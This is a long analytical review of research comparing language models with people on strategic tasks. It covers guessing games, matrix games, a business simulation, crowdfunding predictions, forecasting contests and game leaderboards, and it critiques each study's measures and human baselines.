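The lower guess wins this game by any margin, so a player's mean guess is a poor guide to success. Suppose one player guesses 0 in 60% of games and 50 in the rest, while another always guesses 11. The first player's mean of 20 looks worse than 11, but that player wins 60% of the games between them.

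A model that never names 0 loses to the 37% of professionals who chose 0, so it can win at most 63% of its games against professionals. GPT-4o would probably have beaten most of the professionals who did not choose 0, since they must have averaged about 34.5 (21.73 divided by 0.63). Whether it would have won more than half of all its games depends on how many professionals chose a small positive number, which can't be worked out from the mean or the share of zeros.

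The same division gives about 39.5 for the students who missed the solution. People who missed it therefore made fairly similar guesses in both human groups, and most of the difference between the groups comes from how many people found it. The professionals' depth of 2.06 describes a mixture of people who had solved the game and people who had reasoned about one step.

The formula for reasoning depth also wrongly treats the opponent's number as the average, when in a two-player game one's own guess makes up half of the average. A player who expects the opponent to say 50 would hit the target exactly with 25, not 33.33 (and would win with any number below 50). If each step halves the guess, GPT-4o's 11.2 corresponds to 2.2 steps instead of 3.7, and the professionals' 21.73 to 1.2. The order stays the same, but GPT-4o no longer comes close to four levels of reasoning. Trencsenyi and colleagues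 also had the models count the nested beliefs in their own written reasoning. By that measure, GPT-4o averaged 2.27 steps and Haiku 2.17, although their guesses were 18.5 points apart.

Telling a model to play as a student or a professional did not reproduce the difference between the human groups. GPT-4o averaged 14 when told to be a first-year student without game theory and 10.5 when told to be an expert professor, a difference of 3.5 points, while the real groups differed by almost 14 points.

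Within the year, a new result contradicted the finding that no model chooses 0. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with different prompts. With bare instructions, the model chose 0 in 2 of 100 runs. When the prompt told it to consider what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was, and what such a person should do, it chose 0 in 52 of 100, more often than the professionals. When it also had to predict the opponent's guess in a separate step first, the count fell to 8. Perhaps thinking about the opponent distracts the model, since the opponent's choice doesn't matter in this game.

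Experience can change people's choices as much as professional knowledge does. Grosskopf and Nagel had some of their students play ten rounds against the same partner. Among those who learned their partner's number after each round, 25 of 34 (73.5%) chose 0 in the last round, about twice the professionals' share. Among those who learned only whether they had won, 12 of 46 did. Grosskopf and Nagel attribute most of this to adaptation rather than insight, partly because students who had first played in a large group raised their guesses when they moved to the two-player game, where lower is always better. A "student" baseline can therefore mean 10% or 73.5% optimal play, depending on practice.

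### Sixteen experiments with models as players

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) repeated 16 experiments from five studies of people, published between 1995 and 2023, with language models as the players. The experiments differ in the number of players (from 2 to 24), the multiplier, the statistic that sets the target (the average, median or maximum), and the opponents. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered every experiment 50 times without feedback, for a total of 4,000 answers.

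The prompt described the model's opponents, for instance as first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference, but no people took part. It also assigned the model to the same group, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. This makes the answers hard to interpret, because a model that guesses low against game theorists may be predicting what they will do or imitating a game theorist.

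All five models adjusted their guesses to the description. Alekseenko and colleagues checked six pairs of experiments in which theory or human data predict a lower guess in one than the other, and every model's guesses moved in the predicted direction in all six. Some shifts were very large. Gemini's guesses averaged 24.92 against opponents described as having low scores on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, and 0.38 against those described as having high scores. That gap of more than 24 points is much wider than the 10 to 14 points between the guesses of real students and real conference audiences.

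The models may have been responding to the labels rather than using knowledge of how such people play. In the original experiments, anger led people to choose higher numbers, but sadness had no clear effect. Yet four of the five models guessed higher against sad opponents than against neutral ones, and Gemini went from 0.04 to 13.74.

One of the six checks also rewards a mistake, because it requires a lower guess against conference audiences than against students in the two-player game, where 0 is best against both. A model that always played 0 would fail this check. Llama played almost perfectly against the conference audience, with an average guess of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 4.35, which are exactly what 48 zeros and two guesses of 22 would produce. But its average rose to 18.66 against students, so it gave up a sure win or tie because it treated them as weaker opponents.

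Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that all the models failed to play the dominant strategy, which is too harsh a judgement of Llama's choices but a fair one of its explanations. GPT-4o classified the 500 answers in the two-player games and found none that explained why 0 cannot lose. Llama also averaged 0.72 in the game against 17 game theorists, where 0 is not dominant. It probably recognised the famous equilibrium of 0 and played it in both games, and 0 happens to be the right choice with two players.

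Rewording the prompt could reverse a comparison with professionals. In the two-player game, GPT-4o mini averaged 19.54 against the conference audience, slightly below the professionals' mean of 21.73. When the researchers replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, its average rose to 30.26, above the professionals' mean. The comparison with students did not reverse, because the model's average stayed below their mean of 35.57 under both wordings.

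### When a lower guess is a worse one

The models' averages were mostly lower than those of the people in the original experiments. Alekseenko and colleagues take this to mean that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. Whether models overestimate people's sophistication depends on how their guesses compare with the best guess, which in a large group is the multiplier times the human mean. The next table adds this approximate target for the four many-player experiments with published human means.

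| Human group | Multiplier | Human mean | Approximate target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various faculties | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year students | 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
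| Game theory conference | 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages, 18 are below the human mean, but only 11 are below the target. Llama guessed below the target in all four experiments, and Gemini in three. The two GPT models guessed above it in three of the four, which means they underestimated their opponents. Against first-year students, Claude Sonnet 4 was about one point from the target, while the students' own average was almost ten points above it. Sonnet's guess of 20.6 fits an expected average of about 31, and the students' guesses fit one of about 44. The actual average was 29.31, so in this case Sonnet's guess reflected a more accurate estimate of how strategically the students would play.

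These targets assume that people would play as they did against one another, but they may play differently when they know that a model has joined. The targets also leave out the model's own guess, and including it would lower the target by at most 1.3 points. An average near the target does not guarantee a win, because the target varies from group to group and one of the 17 other players may be closer.

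The equilibrium guess of 0 loses in these games because the other players' guesses raise the target. With guesses of 0, 30 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player who guessed 30 wins. For 0 to win, the target must be less than half of every other guess. This is always true with two players, because the target is a third of the other player's guess, but it is rarely true in a larger group. Against Nagel's students, a player who guessed 2.8, Llama's average, would have faced a target of about 23 and lost to anyone who guessed a number from 3 to 43. Even at the game theory conference, the equilibrium guess would have been about 12 points too low.

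In the two-player game, replacing students with professionals makes opponents harder to beat, but the best choice remains 0. With 18 players, the same change lowers the best guess from about 19 to about 12, so a model whose guess was nearly right against students can be clearly wrong against professionals.

### How a matrix-game study estimated depth

Guessing games are convenient because each guess suggests a depth of reasoning. In most other games, players choose among only two or three options, and the researcher has to infer the depth from how often they choose each one. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) inferred depth this way for 22 models on 13 versions of matrix games, in which a table lists both players' payoffs for every combination of choices. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag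 Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each risks a poor result if the other doesn't.

The method is truncated quantal response equilibrium. "Quantal response" means that players choose better options more often but not always, and "truncated" means that each player considers only opponents who reason less deeply. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Ask the model for its choice 30 times and count the answers.
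2. Assume that the answers come from a mixture of players, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, with level-0 players choosing at random. A Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, sets the share of each level. Its mean, written τ, is the average depth.
3. Turn expected payoffs into probabilities. A level-k player chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(γ*k* × payoff), so deeper players make fewer errors. The number γ adjusts for the game. If γ*k* is 1, for example, an option worth 2 points more is about 7.4 times as likely.
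4. Find the values of τ and γ that make the observed counts most probable, separately for each game.

The estimate varies widely with the game. OpenAI's o1 had a τ of 4.74 in one competitive game and 0.07 in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. o1 may have thought about its choices even where its τ was near 0. In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the formula predicts that everyone above level 0 will defect. The best-fitting depth for a player who always cooperates is therefore 0, however carefully they considered the choice.

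High values of τ can also be misleading. In the two incomplete-information games that Jia and colleagues call Bayesian coordination games, the player does not know which of two payoff tables applies. Several models reached a τ of exactly 4.225. But in both published tables, the first row gives a higher payoff than the second whatever the opponent does. A player can find the best choice without thinking about the opponent, so the result cannot be evidence of four steps of strategic reasoning.

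The figure of 4.225 appears to be a ceiling set by the calculation. Suppose a model makes the better of two choices all 30 times. A higher τ then fits better, because it leaves fewer level-0 players, who would be wrong half of the time. But a computer can include only a limited number of levels, and if τ is too high, part of the population falls beyond the limit and drops out of the sum. With levels up to 10, the two effects balance where

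τ^10 = 10! / 2

which gives τ = 4.225. Jia and colleagues do not state their limit, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. With a limit of 9 or 11, the same 30 answers would have produced a depth of 3.84 or 4.61. The score therefore reflects how consistently a model picked the better option.

### Seventeen models against one human sample

Jia and colleagues report that 17 models outperformed humans. Those 17 come from a pool larger than the study's 22 models, because the comparison also includes versions prompted to reason step by step. The study has 13 such variants, so there may have been as many as 35 entries. That would explain why the researchers place people in the middle tier, an odd description if 17 of 22 models had beaten them.

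The human data come from an experiment that the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published in 1994. Jia and colleagues do not say how many people took part or who they were, so readers cannot tell whether the models beat novices or experts. The comparison also rests on a single game, SW10, in which both players face the same payoffs. The researchers call the comparison a snapshot, not a definitive ranking.

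| Own choice | Opponent chooses first | Opponent chooses second | Opponent chooses third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 51 | 28 |
| Second | 44 | 11 | 43 |
| Third | 43 | 91 | 11 |

Against a random opponent, the third option has the highest average payoff, 48.3, so a level-1 player chooses it. A level-2 player expects this and chooses the second option, which pays 43. A level-3 player expects the second option and returns to the third, which then pays 91. The levels continue to alternate, so a player who takes one step of reasoning makes the same choice as a player who takes three. The mixture in the estimation method does not remove this problem. With a mean depth of 1.5, for example, levels 1 and 3 still prefer the same option.

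Equilibrium play doesn't distinguish the players either, because every option belongs to some equilibrium. Neither player gains by switching if both choose the first option, or if one chooses the second and the other the third. A higher τ in this game therefore means that the formula fits a model's answers best when it assumes a greater depth. It doesn't show that the model would have earned more than the people, which is what "outperform" suggests.

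### Standard and reasoning models

Kader and Lee also found that standard models, which answer directly, showed little strategic depth, unlike reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Two DeepSeek models in the matrix games can be compared more closely because the reasoning model R1 and the standard model V3 share a base model. Over the 13 games, τ averaged 2.5 for R1 and 0.9 for V3. R1 scored higher in ten games, and V3 was slightly ahead in the other three.

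The basic prompt accounts for some of this difference, because it required every model to give only the number of its choice, without any thinking process. R1 could still reason before replying, but V3 had to answer at once. When Jia and colleagues asked V3 to explain its reasoning step by step, its τ rose from 0.18 to 3.27 in the basic Stag Hunt, close to R1's 3.55, and from 1.40 to 2.82 in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, just above R1's 2.72. But V3 remained far behind R1 in the Bayesian games, and its score in a signaling game fell from 3.41 to 0.08. A human baseline would face the same issue, since it is unfair to compare a person who must answer immediately with a model that may think first.

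## Do models make better strategic decisions than managers, MBA students and forecasters?

Managers make decisions that affect one another for years, often without an agreed measure of success, whereas a guessing game ends after one choice and everyone knows what counts as winning. Two studies from early 2026 compared language models with people who have business training or experience. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, did worse than the average MBA student at running a simulated battery company, but better than three MBA-trained investors at predicting which new ventures would raise the most money.

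### Eight years at a battery company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used Back Bay Battery, a computer simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a fictional battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, an emerging technology, bring in the rest. Each year the player submits 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and research spending on five aspects of each. Research spending cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue.

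The difficulty is timing. Around the fourth year, foreign price competition shrinks the established business almost regardless of what the player does. Supercapacitors start to sell well only after several years of concentrated spending, and may never do so. A player who ignores them can earn high profits but usually ends up with a weaker company than at the start, while one who commits too much too early runs out of money. The best results usually come from cutting costs in the old business and investing modestly and early in the new one.

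The simulation also fires the player, ending the run, if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they are more than 20% short for more than three years, or if the company loses money three years in a row.

Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models. A program gave each model the information that a student would see on screen and entered the model's numbers into the simulation. Since Back Bay Battery might have been in the models' training data, the program also replaced identifying names, so that the company became EnergyCo and the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell. When the researchers asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave descriptions that matched the teaching materials, but none gave useful information about "EnergyCo". The new name alone therefore does not trigger recall. But this question did not include the scenario, and a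 model given the full briefing might still have recognised it.

The human baseline comes from 249 second-year MBA students at a leading US university, who played between 2018 and 2025 as part of a course on strategic innovation. Only each student's first full run counts, because later attempts would benefit from hindsight. The students played alone outside class for an hour or two and were told not to use other materials. From 2023 on, some may have asked ChatGPT for help anyway, but the yearly figures show no visible benefit. Students in 2023 to 2025 made about the same profit as those in 2018 and 2020, and about $195 million less revenue.

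The earliest models, such as GPT-3.5, did far worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest composite score, followed by o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four scored above the student average. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below it. Open models generally scored much lower than proprietary ones.

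Allen and McDonald describe this as a rise followed by a decline, but release dates explain only part of the pattern. The tested versions of o3 and o4-mini are both dated 16 April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 scored below the students. Claude Sonnet 4, which came third, is a month newer than both. The results split partly between lighter and heavier models, as well as between older and newer ones.

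The student average is also an imprecise standard because the students' results varied widely. Their mean profit over the eight years was $62.1 million, and the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so a student one standard deviation below the mean would have lost money. A model that beat this average may have outperformed most of the students or fewer than half of them, depending on how the profits were distributed. The percentage of students each model outperformed, the measure Burnell and colleagues prefer, would show which was the case.

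### What the composite score rewards

The composite combines three outcomes. Cumulative profit represents good management of the core business, and cumulative revenue represents expansion. Supercapacitor revenue in the final year represents the company's position for the future. Allen and McDonald leave this last amount out of cumulative revenue to reduce the overlap. They then rescale each outcome so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1, and take the average:

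rescaled outcome = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

composite = (profit + revenue + emerging-technology revenue) / 3

The most extreme runs set the scale, so composite scores from different data sets are comparable only if they use the same limits. Allen and McDonald call the score a simplifying visualisation and say readers should interpret it alongside the three outcomes.

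Those outcomes explain why the later models did badly. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned relatively high profits but had very low revenue and very low sales of the emerging technology. In one case, GPT-5's stated reason for halting supercapacitor research was "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". These models also tended to lose their jobs earlier, which cut off their revenue.

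The composite weights its three outcomes equally, but growth counts for more than profit because two of the outcomes measure growth. Among the models, those two, cumulative revenue and emerging-technology revenue, have a correlation of 0.763, so including both comes close to counting growth twice. If the three rescaled outcomes vary by about the same amount, each outcome's share of the variation in the composite is the sum of its correlations with all three outcomes (including 1 with itself), divided by the total of those sums.

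| Outcome | Correlation with profit | Correlation with revenue | Correlation with emerging revenue | Sum | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative profit | 1 | 0.508 | 0.200 | 1.708 | 29% |
| Cumulative revenue | 0.508 | 1 | 0.763 | 2.271 | 38% |
| Emerging-technology revenue | 0.200 | 0.763 | 1 | 1.963 | 33% |

By this estimate, the two growth outcomes account for 71% of the variation between models and profit for 29%. Revenue also correlates with profit, so it is not a pure measure of growth, but a model that concentrates on profit is still at a disadvantage.

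Suppose that one player has rescaled scores of 0.8 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.2 for the emerging technology, and another scores 0.5 on all three. If the three outcomes count equally, the second player wins by 0.50 to 0.47. If profit counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the first player wins by 0.55 to 0.50. GPT-5 has the kind of category profile that would gain from such a change, but whether it would overtake the students depends on its exact scores.

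Either weighting could be reasonable, because nobody told the players which outcome to pursue. The models were asked only to make "the requested strategic decisions". The students also had no explicit goal, but they were taking a course on how new technologies displace established firms, so they had good reason to expect the simulation to reward investment in supercapacitors. If GPT-5 took profit to be the aim, it pursued that aim rather well. But few boards would want a manager to earn profits by neglecting the company's future, and part of a strategist's skill is to see this without being told. The low composite is therefore some evidence of a weakness in GPT-5, but it doesn't separate poor judgement from a different reading of the task.

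### Other instructions and an easier mode

Allen and McDonald tested this second explanation by telling the models to maximise revenue from the emerging technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but still worse than the lighter models had done with the neutral prompt. Misunderstanding the goal therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole deficit. However, the new prompt set a deadline of "the end of year 10" for a simulation that lasts eight years, so a model that took it literally could plan for sales that would come too late.

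The same instruction hurt the models that had led earlier. Models such as o3-mini spent so much on the new technology that the core business lost money, and they were fired much sooner in the simulation. Average scores fell, but newer models now tended to score higher than older ones. The decline among recent models thus disappeared when the goal was explicit instead of vague.

In the simulation's basic mode, nobody can be fired. GPT-5 and o3 again earned high profits while getting little revenue from the emerging technology, so their preference for the old business does not depend on the firing rule. Removing the rule did change the ranking, with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, coming first and o3-mini dropping noticeably. Allen and McDonald explain in an endnote that o3-mini had often succeeded in the harder mode because its cautious pricing kept it from being fired, and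 that it had invested very little in supercapacitors. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the best models excelled by timing their investments skilfully.

The finding that GPT-5 and o3 favoured current profit over future growth when left to choose holds up under both checks. But the results do not support the claim that frontier models in general had become worse strategists, because GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, ranked first in basic mode. No student played that mode, so GPT-5.2's result cannot be compared with a human score. The project's public leaderboard, *BBB Benchmark*, describes results in the harder mode as improvement followed by a recent regression. The newest models in the published study date from December 2025, so it does not show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

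Allen and McDonald call the student scores "contextual reference points rather than a direct apples-to-apples comparison", mainly because of the course and the uncontrolled setting. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, nevertheless cite the study as showing that language models outperform human decision-makers in simulations "with well-defined payoffs". But several leading models in it scored below the students, and its payoffs were deliberately left open.

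### Thirty crowdfunding ventures

Csaszar and colleagues chose a task with a clear outcome. They asked models and people which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All predictions date from a 72-hour window around 1 November 2025, before the campaigns had closed, so no model could have memorised the answers. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive. The predictions had no influence on the ventures, so the task covers judging opportunities but not acting on them, which is also part of strategy.

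Everyone read anonymous summaries of about 500 words written by GPT-5, one of the contestants. This may have helped the GPT-5 models, which placed second to fifth, although Gemini 2.5 Pro came first without any such advantage.

Each of the 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers also recruited managers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 346 after excluding those who had failed attention checks or seemed to have used AI. Each manager made only three comparisons, and the researchers pooled the answers into a single ranking. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. All three were current students or recent graduates of a highly ranked MBA programme, with experience in fields such as banking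 and venture capital.

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted order with the actual one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect order gives 1, and a random order gives 0 on average. The table also includes a later round that had 26 other projects and no human participants. Labels such as 8B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

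| Evaluator | 30 projects | 26 later projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 (default, high and low reasoning) | 0.71, 0.69, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.69, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat, reasoner) | 0.62, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 0.55, 0.40, 0.52 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning, non-reasoning) | 0.48, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.46 |
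| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.48, 0.45 | 0.46, 0.43 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Middle investor | 0.36 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | – |
| Lowest investor | 0.04 | – |

Solving the formula for *d* makes these numbers easier to picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically placed a project about 6 places from its true position, the best investor about 9, and the managers about 11. Random guessing would be off by about 12. (These are root-mean-square distances, which give large misses extra weight.)

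Csaszar and colleagues also report how often each evaluator put two projects in the right order. Gemini did so for 79% of pairs. The paper gives the best investor's figure as 67% in the results but as roughly 60% in the introduction and discussion. The investor's correlation of 0.45 fits 67% much better, so Gemini's lead over the best human was about 12 percentage points, not 19.

The managers did much better on another measure. Investors care mostly about finding the few big successes, so the researchers compared the money raised by each evaluator's five favourites with the money raised by the actual top five. The managers' favourites raised 85% as much as the top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's. The managers ranked ninth of the 23 evaluators and ahead of 11 models, although all 19 models had beaten them on rank correlation.

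This reversal depends on two projects, a controller ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, which raised $481,926 and $428,684, together 78% of the top five's total. An evaluator whose five favourites included both captured at least 78% of that total, while one who missed either could capture at most about two thirds. Twelve evaluators captured more than 83%, and all the others captured about half or less. The measure is relevant to investors, but in this sample it mostly reflects whether an evaluator picked both projects.

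### Whom the managers and investors represent

The 0.19 describes a ranking assembled from the answers of hundreds of managers, who each saw six of the 30 projects, so it is not any individual's result. As with the averaged judgments in Collins and colleagues' study, a typical individual may well have done worse. But the managers had less reason to try hard than the investors, who received $400 each and competed for another $400. The managers earned $7.50 and a chance at one of five bonuses of $25 to $100, with winners drawn at random from the most accurate tenth. Each manager made only three comparisons, so one in eight would get them all right by flipping a coin, and winning a bonus was largely luck. The consent form described accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which may have led some managers to guess what other people would choose.

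The three investors had a clearer incentive and a complete task, but they cannot represent investors in general. Their correlations run from 0.04 to 0.45, and a fourth investor could easily have fallen outside that range. None of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model. If they were a random sample and a share *p* of all investors would beat Gemini, the chance that none of the three did would be (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below 63%. The result is therefore compatible with more than half of all investors being better than Gemini, though that is unlikely given how well Gemini did. The three were also not a random sample, and a veteran of crowdfunding might know things about backers that a recent MBA graduate does not.

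Comparing the best model with the best human also favours the larger group, because a group of 19 has more chances to produce a lucky high score than a group of three. The median model scored 0.48 and the median investor 0.36, a difference of 0.12. Even the difference of 0.29 between Gemini and the best investor was borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.063. Csaszar and colleagues count it as significant because they use a 90% confidence level instead of the more common 95%.

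The later round suggests that the top of the ranking reflects more than luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the three versions of GPT-5, which had all finished in the top five of the first round, took the first four places. Lower down, scores changed a lot. GPT-5 mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.31 to 0.52, which would have put it above the best investor of the first round. Each investor's score comes from a single set of 30 projects, so it might also have changed in another round. The data support the claim that the best models of late 2025 ranked ventures better than this pool of managers did, since the gap of 0.55 is far larger than chance would explain. The evidence that they beat professional investors is much weaker.

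### An open contest and a selected team

Forecasting contests offer much larger human samples. They need them because some questions are far easier than others, so a forecaster's hit rate means little on its own. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that forecasters can only be ranked against each other, so the human groups in a contest provide the standard of comparison.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with weekly questions about current events for forecasters "new and experienced" (Metaculus, 2026). AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup. On 20 August, shortly before the season ended, a bot called laertes led the best human by a modest margin, 661 points to 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places,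 according to the standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that enters such systems.

First place in an open contest shows that at least one AI system outscored everyone who took part, but not how good those people were. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses, reports that a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring contest, in the top 3%. It also finished 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, ahead of only 21 of them. Everyone who beat the bot was therefore a regular, and the other 1,076 entrants mainly improved its percentile. Points in the contest add up over the season, so people who forecast only occasionally have little chance. A bot can easily answer every question and revise its forecasts, which is a real advantage in practice but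 reflects persistence as well as judgement.

The other comparison uses people whom Metaculus selected for their skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), though this does not prove that the teams are equal. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to one of about 6 points for the bots. The professionals' 20-point lead in spring 2025 lies well outside this range, so the bots have almost certainly caught up a great deal, but it is still uncertain whether they have drawn level.

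The tie also depends on which bots make up the team. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the professionals' lead grew to 12.08 points. When he ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The same season's results can therefore support the claims that professionals and bots are level, that professionals are clearly ahead, and that the best individual forecasters are still human.

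These results don't contradict the Cup's. The Cup tests whether any AI entrant can finish ahead of a large field, in which most people are amateurs and some take part only briefly, while the team comparison tests whether the best bots together match a small group with proven skill. The team comparison is more useful to an organisation that currently relies on professional forecasters, but one that relies on whichever employee is interested would learn more from the Cup, especially from the bots' position among regular participants. Either result is relevant only if the organisation would use the same kind of system as those tested. The leading AI forecasters are usually specialised products from start-ups, with a harness built for forecasting, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

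Matching proven experts can be weaker evidence of skill if the questions contain a good answer that both sides can copy. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Some of the questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse on these questions than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore have outscored most of them by repeating the price.

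## What can a game leaderboard say about human level when few or no people play?

Many leaderboards for strategy games have no human group, unlike forecasting contests, which give people and AI systems the same questions. These leaderboards compare language models with each other, with calculated perfect play, with difficulty levels chosen by a game's designers, or with programs that people wrote. In one prominent case, researchers matched a system against a single champion. These comparisons can support conclusions about people, but usually narrower ones than the phrase "human level" suggests.

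### Ratings among models

Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions, runs a platform on which language models play chess, two-player poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, two of eight players secretly cooperate to eliminate the others, who try to expose them through discussion and votes. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments in all three games among up to eleven models available in February 2026, with no human players.

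In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. The researchers then looked for the ratings that best explained all the results together. On the usual Elo scale, two ratings predict a score as follows, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1325 and o3 had one of 1009, so Gemini should score about 86% against o3. This prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would not change it. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they gave the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, a rating of 0. Gemini's rating means that it is 1325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, and it can't be compared with a chess club member's rating of 1325.

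Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also matched the models against the chess program Stockfish at several skill levels, which gives a rough link to a rating list of chess programs. They warn that this link is less reliable outside the range of levels they used, and the list doesn't cover people. Their records of illegal moves are better evidence than the ratings that two of the models played below club level. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five extra attempts per game to produce a valid move, and club players seldom try to make illegal moves. However, a person would normally see a board, while the models had only text.

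The poker score is also relative. It measures how many big blinds (a fixed forced bet) a model won per 100 hands, and since one player's winnings are another's losses, the ten scores add up to zero. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Spread over nine opponents, GPT-5 mini's losses raised each opponent's score by 10.5 on average, which is more than Gemini 3 Flash's total profit of 5.5. Grok 4 came third with 27.1 because it won heavily against weak opponents, though it had a winning record against only three of the nine. A model with a positive score won money overall against these opponents, but professionals might have beaten all ten models.

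The rankings also change from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it folded too many hands. The rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16 for the ten models that played both, while between chess and Werewolf it is 0.62 for the eight that played both. Kader and Lee found that a model's place relative to people can also change with the game, so one human result in chess would not establish the human level in poker.

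### Perfect play in newly generated games

*GENSTRAT* generates two-player betting games with unfamiliar rules because language models' training data covers chess and poker extensively. In one game, players may peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and each player then secretly chooses to press, hold or bluff. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games. Nine models played in the spring of 2026, and three newer ones played in September. They played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time. GPT-6 Astra finished first, 0.72 chips per game above the average model, but its lead over the next three was too small to be certain.

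For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate equilibrium play and use it as an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player cannot lose on average over both seats, so its opponent can at best break even. Five frontier models broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal and a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

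Nobody tested people against this opponent, but even the best player could at best break even, so no human could outscore the frontier models by more than about a quarter of a chip per deal.

However, a player can break even without playing perfectly. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, somebody who always plays rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, but will lose every round to one who notices the habit. The models seldom randomised as equilibrium play requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same position. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this, but their calculation considers each deviation separately and assumes equilibrium play everywhere else. A good human player might win more than the models do from weak opponents by noticing their mistakes. The 27 games also exclude most of the hardest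 ones, which were too large to solve.

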